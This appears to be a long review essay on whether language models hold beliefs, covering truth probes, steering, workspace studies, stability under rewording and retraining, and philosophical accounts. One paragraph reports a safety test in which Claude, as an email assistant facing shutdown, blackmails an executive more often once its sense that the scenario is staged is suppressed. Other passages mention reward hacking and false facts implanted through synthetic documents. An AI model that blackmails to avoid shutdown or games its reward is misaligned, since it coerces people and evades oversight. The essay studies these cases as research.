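Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, to study what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. For example, they might tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer.

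To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. If 50% of the activations produced "Paris" and 20% produced "New York" (invented figures), the difference would be 0.3. The table gives the median difference on factual questions, where a positive number means the correct answer was produced more often.

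| What the prompt added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
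| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Stating the false answer as fact had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure doesn't just detect which words are in the prompt. But the instructions had a larger effect than the sources. In Gemma, the measure differed by 0.48 between the two instructions and by 0.18 between the two sources. In Llama, the differences were 0.14 and 0.07. An encyclopedia's claim is some evidence about the capital of France, but an order to defer to the user isn't evidence about it at all. A state that responds more to the order therefore looks more like acceptance, in Bratman's sense, than belief. The comparison isn't decisive, because the instructions were very strongly worded and even a good encyclopedia can't make it likely that New York is in France.

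Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether these states affect the answer. They took an activation that produced the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the rest of the reasoning, rescaling the result each time to keep its original length. On factual questions, this moved the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction in 67–85% of cases, depending on the model and on which answer they amplified. The rates were similar for questions about what a pronoun refers to. Such a shift would happen about half the time by chance, and it counted as a success even if the model's answer stayed the same. For example, a drop in Paris's lead over New York from 4.0 to 3.8 would count, although the model would still answer "Paris".

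The larger problem is that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the representation of Paris a belief. Chalmers insists that interpreting a system requires propositions and attitudes, and "Paris" is not a proposition, since it is neither true nor false. A model that writes "The capital is certainly not New York" also has New York in its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but a long rebuttal would mention New York many times. Adding an activation that produces "New York" could then make that answer more likely simply by acting as a hint.

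They also tested whether models can monitor these states. They labelled questions low, medium or high by how strongly an answer was present, and showed the model 30 labelled examples without explaining the labels. The model then labelled new questions, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42–48% of the time and Llama 46–54%. On pronouns, Gemma was right 39–43% of the time, and Llama was barely above chance.

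The model might have done this from the wording of the questions alone, so they added an activation for the false answer without changing the text. Gemma then gave the label "high" for the false answer on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%. The labels therefore depend partly on the internal state. But an added activation for New York may affect later layers much as the words "New York" would, and the model could have learned from the examples to choose "high" whenever a false answer was present. Even if the model can detect that it is representing a city, that is a lesser ability than detecting what it believes about the city.

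### Information available for report and reasoning

Stich's subdoxastic states guide processing but are unavailable to general reasoning, so one might identify judgments by how widely their content is available. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure this. Their main idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and set aside whether the models have experiences.

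Their method finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Let h be the activation at a middle layer and h_final an activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. They compute

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts. This matrix records how a small change in each entry of h changes each entry of h_final. The model already has a fixed matrix that turns h_final into a score for every token, and multiplying that matrix by J shows which changes in h make each word more likely, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it happens to say in one context. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation built from a few of these directions its J-space component, and argue that it works as a workspace. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation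 in the activations.

Changing this component can change the model's conclusions as well as its words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" made it answer "6", although the prompt names neither animal. In 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the answer, and that the direction for "spider" doesn't already contain "8".

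A single change to the activations can also alter the model's answers to several kinds of question. Replacing France with China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They tended to fail when the original concept was weakly present in the workspace.

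Other information guides the output without passing through the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The state that kept it writing in Spanish was evidently separate from the one it used to answer questions.

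The state that controls line breaks fits Stich's description even better. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the workspace. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Asking Stich's speaker about her stored grammar doesn't make it available to her reasoning, but asking this model about line length brought the character count into the workspace. The same information can therefore occur in both a subdoxastic state and an available one, and a probe for line length might read either.

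Researchers could test a truth direction by splitting it into a workspace component and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did with probes for unstated intermediate concepts. In their experiments, the workspace component made up only 10–15% of each probe's direction, but swapping it changed the model's answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the workspace component fixed. If steering with a truth direction worked only through the remainder, without changing the workspace, the direction would be a poor candidate for a judgment.

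Availability excludes subdoxastic states but not other states that aren't judgments. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its workspace, but thinking of oranges isn't taking anything to be true. Suppositions are also available, since a model can reason from them without accepting them.

The workspace may also lack whole propositions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. Dawlah and colleagues had difficulty recovering who did what to whom from the workspace, which also suggests that it lacks propositions. However, it may have structure that current methods miss.

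The result that looks most like a judgment comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. A judgment that the scenario was staged should affect both reasoning and action in this way. But removing the directions could have prevented the model from considering whether the scenario was staged, rather than making it conclude that the scenario was real. Replacing the direction for "fake" with the one for "real" would be a better test, because the model could still consider the question.

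*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. They see close parallels with the human workspace, but they treat a system's monitoring of itself as a further requirement for consciousness. They also point to earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. So even when a model can report a state, its reports about its own processing may be unreliable. In the same collection, Neel Nanda independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the evidence doesn't come entirely from Anthropic's own models.

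### Abnormal activations and unchanged beliefs

Steering can also put a model into a state it would never normally enter. In the invented example, adding 5w instead of 0.5w gives (10.3, −4.5), with a score of 24.6. If no ordinary sentence produces an entry above 3, the later layers receive input unlike anything in their training, and a strange answer may show only that steering disrupted those layers.

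Rescaling the steered activation to the original length partly fixes this. The original activation, (0.3, 0.5), has a length of about 0.58, while the steered one, (1.3, 0.0), has a length of 1.3. Rescaling gives about (0.58, 0.0), with a score of about 0.67, and lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.66. This prevents extreme values, but an activation of normal length can still point in a direction that no sentence produces.

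The normal activations may also lie along a curve. The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues on steering that follows the shape of a model's activations. Suppose that as a model becomes more confident, its activation moves along a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The halfway point on the curve is about (0.71, 0.71), but a straight line between the ends passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the model's normal activations. Researchers who steered along the straight line might conclude that the model doesn't use the state, even though steering along the curve would have changed its output smoothly.

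Changing an activation may change what a model says without changing what it takes to be true, even if the new activation is normal. Steele and colleagues found that models use two mechanisms to keep Anna's belief about the cup separate from its real colour. One holds a colour, and the other, which they call the router, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Moving the colour component from one kind of question to the other shifted the answer 87–95% of the way in three models, compared with a floor of about 3%. The representation of "blue" therefore seems to be much the same whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks it is. The difference lies in how the model selects the colour, so a probe or steering vector that targets the colour alone would miss whether the model treats it as real or as Anna's belief.

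An intervention that makes the model answer "blue" when asked for the cup's real colour might have changed the colour the model has recorded for the cup, or it might have made the model answer from Anna's point of view. Asking whether Anna is mistaken could help to tell these apart. The model should now answer that she is right if the recorded colour has changed, but still answer that she is wrong if the intervention only made it answer the colour question from her point of view.

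## Evidence from rewording, new context and retraining

A state isn't working as a belief if it changes for no reason or if no evidence can change it. Someone who believes that the bakery closes at five should still believe it after a friend misspells "bakery" or changes the subject to football, but she should change her mind if she sees a notice announcing new hours. Dies, Maynard and colleagues note in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) that the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb makes stability a condition of rational belief. On his account, established beliefs should survive small, justified changes in the evidence.

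People's judgments often shift with wording and repetition. In a survey experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Lynn Hasher and colleagues found in 1977 that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition has this effect even on falsehoods that contradict what people know. But hardly anyone stops believing that Paris is in France after reading about an imaginary town. People's opinions and their beliefs about half-known facts seem to be quite unstable, while their beliefs about familiar facts seem to change very little, so it is fair to allow models the same degrees of instability. An exact comparison would require giving people the same altered statements that researchers give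 to models.

### Scores before and after a premise

Schouten and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a truth direction responds to the preceding sentences. They recorded a probe's score for each claim alone, then after a relevant premise, the same premise negated, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters. In one example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the claim "The children are wet". The models were versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

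A relevant premise should change the score, and the other material mostly shouldn't. To compare the two, they divided the change after an irrelevant premise by the change after the relevant one. Suppose a claim scores 0.50 alone, 0.75 after a relevant premise and 0.70 after an irrelevant one. The error is then

|0.70 − 0.50| / |0.75 − 0.50| = 0.8.

On school science questions, one probe for Llama 2 7B gave claims an average score of 0.50 when they were presented alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. These changes are reasonable, but the probe's average error was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters, so random characters changed the score about as much as relevant premises did. The researchers had trained this probe on claims without premises, and training it with premises lowered the errors to 0.58 and 0.52.

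The error measure ignores whether a score rose or fell, so irrelevant premises could have raised some scores and lowered others, whereas relevant premises moved the average scores the right way. The probe's direction therefore seems to carry information about how a premise bears on a claim, but with enough noise to make any single reading unreliable.

Negated premises are harder to judge, because two different responses are reasonable. If the prompt says it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a model could accept the denial and stop using that premise to work out when New York's days are shortest, or it could ignore the denial and rely on prior knowledge. Schouten and colleagues measured how far probe scores departed from each pattern. For the same science probe, the departure was 0.21 from the first pattern and 1.36 from the second, so its scores mostly followed the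 prompt. Training OLMo to follow instructions strengthened this tendency in its later layers. A probe that detects what the text presents as true would behave this way.

They also tested whether the model uses the direction in inference. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" and scored the claim that followed. Scores fell for claims that the premise supported and rose for claims that it contradicted. If later layers had just copied the shift, scores for both kinds of claim should have moved the same way, so this is good evidence that the model uses the direction in inference. However, the largest change was only about ten percentage points, and the researchers measured it with the same direction rather than in the model's answers.

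### Ratings of an unfinished story

A longer text gives a model more chances to update. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, stopped Llama 3.1 8B after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They calculated each rating as

y = (1/10) × Σ i·p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to answering with the number i. In one story, happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

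Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations for the story alone, before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then compressed the six ratings into two dimensions, making a map on which each story traced a path. A map made from the activations arranged the emotions in much the same way, and distances on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. The map also resembled one that psychologists had made from people's ratings of emotion words. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, as the distances on the map would suggest.

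Bigelow and colleagues call the points on these paths belief states, in a sense that comes from Bayesian statistics. They treat a model as weighing hypotheses c about the text x it has read, so that the probability of an output y is

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c, x) p(c | x) dc.

The belief is the weight p(c | x), such as the weight on the hypothesis that this is a sad story. A reader can give that hypothesis a high weight without believing that anyone fell into a hole. At most, the model judges something about the story. The ratings are also only a rough measure of such weights, because a model that is certain of 5 and a model split evenly between 0 and 10 both get y = 0.5.

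Still, the ratings changed when something relevant happened, which is one of the two things stability requires. The study used one small model and hand-picked concepts that applied to whole stories, so it doesn't show whether the model updates claims about the world as sensibly.

### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether a direction for factual answers keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They put yes/no questions to Gemma 3 27B, supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, then

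margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)],

summed over the questions. Suppose that for "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" the answer "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3.

In a simple prompt, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", when it should answer every question wrongly, and showed it a few examples. The margin then became negative, meaning that the probe scored the non-factual answers higher than the factual ones. The probe had evidently learned to identify the answer that was expected in context. In training, that had also been the factual answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a probe trained this way can fail even when a different linear probe could still recover the truth.

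Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, to find a direction that didn't reverse with the instructions. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discussed its own consciousness and one in which it came to describe itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. For example, "Yes" came to score as more factual than "No" in answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (the felt qualities of experience).

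Neither conversation gave the model good evidence for such a change, so a stable belief should have survived. The change was mostly confined to the topic, though, so it doesn't look like random noise. A science fiction story clearly labelled as fiction in the prompt had a much weaker effect, which suggests that the model doesn't respond to all text in the same way. The researchers think it may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. In another test, two models argued for and against their own consciousness, and the scores swung back and forth. A person who reads out both sides of a debate doesn't change her mind with every speech, so the direction may have been tracking what the current speaker would say.

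### Misspellings, odd word order and translation

Rewording a statement without changing its meaning is a stricter test, because it gives the model no new evidence. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models from four families. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged their clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

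To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they calculated its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Unfamiliar text has a higher perplexity because the model predicts it less well.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 0.96 with a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own probability of answering "true". All three figures fell as perplexity rose, and about as steeply for questions that the model normally answered correctly. The probe's AUC fell fastest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B.

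Most tests of this kind train a probe on ordinary text and try it on altered text, so a failure may come from the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered text, and concluded that the information itself had become harder to recover. Negating the statements had no effect on their neural-network probe, which is further evidence that the earlier failures with negation came from the probes. Results also depend on the layer probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain facts in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes from middle layers handled them well.

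*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers. A direction that separated honest from dishonest responses had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases. This result alone doesn't show whether the models' states changed or the direction was fitted to particular wordings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the latter. Probes trained on one kind of truthfulness often failed on another, but training on all kinds together worked well, so a general direction existed that the narrower training had missed.

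Even the results of Haller and colleagues don't show that beliefs disappear when the wording changes. Someone who can't read a sentence because it is badly misspelled or in French still has beliefs about its subject, but can't tell which of them the sentence concerns. Translation lowered the AUC without making the text measurably less predictable, so a model may predict French text well but still connect it poorly with what it learned in English. To separate failures of understanding from failures of belief, researchers could ask the model to restore each altered sentence to plain English and use only those it restores correctly.

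### How to count a retraction

Dies and colleagues tested how much truth judgments in sixteen open models depend on statements that are neither true nor false. They used the statements about cities, medicines and word meanings from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, including those about invented things. They added statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The models' training data probably mentioned Bikini Bottom, but not the invented city of Norminsk.

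The P-StaT framework compares a test's verdicts before and after a change. A retraction is a true statement that the test classifies as true before the change but not after it. For probes, the change was retraining with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled "true". For prompts, it was putting 100 of those statements before the question. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all the true test statements, across the sixteen models.

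| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

These percentages understate the instability because they include true statements that the test did not initially classify as true. Among the true statements it did classify as true, the retraction rate was about 47% for probes on word meanings and 59% for prompts on cities.

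The probe figures don't describe models changing their minds, however, since the models and their activations stayed exactly the same. Return to the invented activations in which true statements give (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and made-up ones (0, −1). A simple probe that separates true statements from the rest has w = (1.5, 1) and b = −0.875. If made-up statements count as true, the same method gives w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0.875. Take a true statement with a weak truth signal and the activation (0.05, 1). Its scores are

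1.5 × 0.05 + 1 − 0.875 = 0.2 and 1.5 × 0.05 − 1 + 0.875 = −0.05.

The verdict changes from true to not true because the researchers changed the labels. The experiment is still useful because it suggests that a probe could easily confuse invented statements with ordinary factual ones. Invented statements caused far more retractions than fictional ones, so they probably lie closer to factual statements in the activations.

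The prompt figures are better evidence about the models. A hundred sentences about imaginary places are no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, and few people would doubt it after reading them. But even without the extra sentences, the models called only about 61% of the true statements about cities true, so the multiple-choice format may have caused some of the errors. The test also lacked a control prompt with 100 ordinary true sentences, which would show how much of the effect came from length alone.

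### Facts implanted by training

Another way to test stability is to give a model a false belief and see how well the belief holds up. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on synthetic documents. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that assumed the fact was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

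Three tests measured how deeply the model believed the fact. The first checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second checked whether it held on to the fact when challenged. The third checked whether its activations for the fact resembled those for facts it had learned normally.

Direct edits did badly throughout. Prompts worked well on the related tasks, but the model often gave up the fact when another model argued against it. Facts taught through synthetic documents usually survived four rounds of argument, even when the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the exceptions. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but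 correctly called it false when asked to find errors in a text. In a test with Qwen3-32B, extra reasoning made almost no difference to whether facts from synthetic documents survived.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim was implanted through prompts or documents. A probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim that a model will keep asserting when challenged and for one that it will soon stop asserting. We should expect this if the probe detects a current judgment, or what the prompt presents as true, rather than a standing belief.

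Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

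Retraining can disturb more than stability under questioning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training on documents about a single false fact weakened a model's ability to tell real places and things from invented ones (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*). By contrast, a person who acquires one false belief about baking doesn't usually become less sure which cities exist.

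Sutradhar and Roger's own method trains one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start. At test time, they insert a new false fact in the tag. They count a response as belief if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also became much less prominent in the middle layers. Under pressure, the model abandoned the fact more often than models trained on that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only "behaves as if it believes".

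An implanted belief should also affect what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world where people see reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective) as helpful for AI safety. Believing this was meant to keep the model from becoming generally badly behaved after it learned to reward hack, but the training didn't prevent that. The model may not have believed the documents, or its belief may not have affected how it generalised from later training.

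### No beliefs, or short-lived judgments

Instability might mean that language models have no beliefs and that probes detect a changing mixture of features that correlate with truth, or that models make many short-lived judgments but have few standing beliefs. Both views predict that verdicts will vary between contexts, but they differ about what happens within one. If a model is making judgments, it should draw consequences from a claim and use them for as long as the context lasts, whereas otherwise its verdicts on related questions should vary more or less independently.

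The effect of random characters on Llama 2 counts against calling these states judgments, although that model is old and the noise fell by about half when the probe's training included premises. The prompted facts count in favour, because models used a false claim in the prompt to write code and make estimates that never mentioned it. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the new fact was not in the training data, so the model could act on it without a standing belief in it. Some of these cases may be what Bratman calls acceptance, since a person who adopts a claim only for the task at hand will also drop it readily when someone objects.

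There is some evidence of standing beliefs too. Scores for basic science did not reverse in the conversations that reversed other scores, and plausible facts that models learned from synthetic documents persisted through sustained argument. If every conversation creates a separate believer, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, these believers must share many beliefs that come from the weights.

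Role-play makes the short-lived states harder to interpret, because a judgment made during a conversation could belong to the character the model is playing. Researchers could test this by ending the conversation about consciousness or chakras with a request to drop the role, then scoring the same questions again. If the original scores returned at once, the model had probably kept track of its earlier view throughout. If the scores stayed reversed, and the model also defended the new answers and drew conclusions from them, it would be more reasonable to say that the conversation had changed its judgment.

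## Evidence from behaviour, and where it conflicts with internal readings

A model behaves as a believer would if it defends an answer, draws conclusions from it and keeps to it after a user ends a role-play. Interpretivists, who follow Davidson and Dennett, attribute a belief wherever doing so explains a system's behaviour well. On their view, this behaviour is enough to show that the model believes the answer, whatever a probe detects.

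On the interpretivist view, a truth direction is not necessary for belief. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Opponents can exploit this pattern even if nothing in the program represents discovered attacks. A model's beliefs could similarly be patterns in what it does, with no common internal cause for a probe to find. A truth direction isn't sufficient either. If a model had a perfect one but its answers and actions followed no pattern, an interpretivist would say it believed nothing.

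### What makes an explanation good

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it. If a person wants coffee, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

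Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs by these criteria, because treating it as a table of stored replies predicts its mistakes better. They think language models are different. A model that reads that Lu is a professor of French history may then say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict these answers by assuming that the model believes what it read about Lu. An explanation based on weights and training data would also be correct, but too complicated to work with.

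The hypothesis would fail if a model's answers were inconsistent about nearly everything. The retraction rates that Dies and colleagues found count against it, at least for the open models they tested. The best evidence for it is that Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted the answers of the most capable models.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from language against the view that language models resemble libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it traces back to a word that a person wrote. They first defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. They reply that the words in a new sentence trace back to the training text, and that the model combines them intelligibly because it was trained on intelligible text.

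New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In another example, a model draws a picture from keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them. On a standard theory from Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it, so if the model's names refer, the model seems to have intentions.

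Perhaps people supply the intentions instead. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the same prompt could come from a random generator. Readers might give the name its meaning by interpreting it. But a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain wouldn't be speaking English, even though English speakers could learn about the weather from it.

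Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from a similar premise and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. The disagreement is therefore largely about which is more obvious, that the new names mean something or that the model lacks the intentions. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that only the new names lack meaning, and they claim only that the examples provide some evidence for attitudes.

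Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish what a model believes about Robespierre. Further questions would help show whether the model uses "Marion Starlight" as another name for him. If it does, it should say that Starlight was born in Arras. If it invents a different birthplace each time, the name probably belongs to a fictional character loosely based on him.

### Belief at the surface

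Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions to act and react. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish narrow versions of this view, such as Stalnaker's, from wide ones, which also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel defends a wide version in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Under his superficialism, whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, namely facts about behaviour, experience and the transitions between mental states that we can define in terms of behaviour and experience. Brain states and low-level architecture matter only because they support these dispositions. He compares belief to extraversion, which is a matter of acting and feeling as extraverts do, whatever happens in the brain.

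Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different internal architecture. We could invent the word "schmelieve" for Jordan's state, but we would want another word for what the two friends have in common. That word would be the useful one, because we could use it to predict what either friend would say, buy or secretly think. He suggests that "believe" already has this meaning, or ought to.

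Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in his account of belief, so he thinks a system without any could be at most a borderline believer. For such systems he proposes the term "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a claim if it consistently states the claim when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, draws straightforward conclusions from it, and keeps doing so until it meets contrary evidence. In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models probably met these conditions for familiar facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then cobalt in the same reply. Much stronger models have appeared since, so models now probably believe* more than they did.

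Several of these conditions resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of coherence and use. Probes can therefore provide evidence of belief*, for instance by finding a state that makes a model more likely to draw the right conclusion later. But belief* is the disposition itself, and the state would only be a cause of it.

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko disagrees with Schwitzgebel about the ordinary concept of belief. According to Schwitzgebel, Posłajko holds that people think of beliefs as stored internal states that cause behaviour. If no such states exist, the concept is misleading and needs revision, although statements about what people believe can still be true and useful. Schwitzgebel replies that people ordinarily think of beliefs both as stored causes and as dispositions. We say that people act as they do "because" of what they believe, but we also say that a glass broke because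 it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. If Posłajko is right about the ordinary concept, researchers who look for stored states are looking for what most people mean by "belief". But on either philosopher's view, failing to find those states would not show that it is false to say a model believes something.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that the systems people talk to are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes a claim if an appropriate way of interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. Interpretivists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on whether the system really believes anything. People can therefore use the term whether they accept some attributions of mental states to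 language models or reject them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) calls these two camps inflationists and deflationists.

Chalmers argues that inconsistency doesn't rule out quasi-beliefs, because a core of consistent behaviour is enough, and a model can lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it contradicts itself. The condition may also be too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its user, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to be only one of degree. Requiring an interpretation to explain behaviour better than simpler alternatives, as Lederman and Mahowald do, could exclude ELIZA. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial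 systems. That would be a serious fault in a theory of belief, but it matters less for a stipulated term like "quasi-belief", as long as nobody treats a quasi-belief as proof of a belief.

Chalmers also thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The quasi-agents in two conversations with the same model could therefore have different quasi-beliefs without contradiction.

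### Whether research should start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede favour behavioural evidence for methodological reasons. They criticise what they call the common-sense methodology, in which researchers list the functions of belief, desire and intention, look for an internal representation that performs the functions on exactly one list, and conclude that the model has that attitude. Their main worry about belief is that researchers can't use a probe to distinguish it from acceptance.

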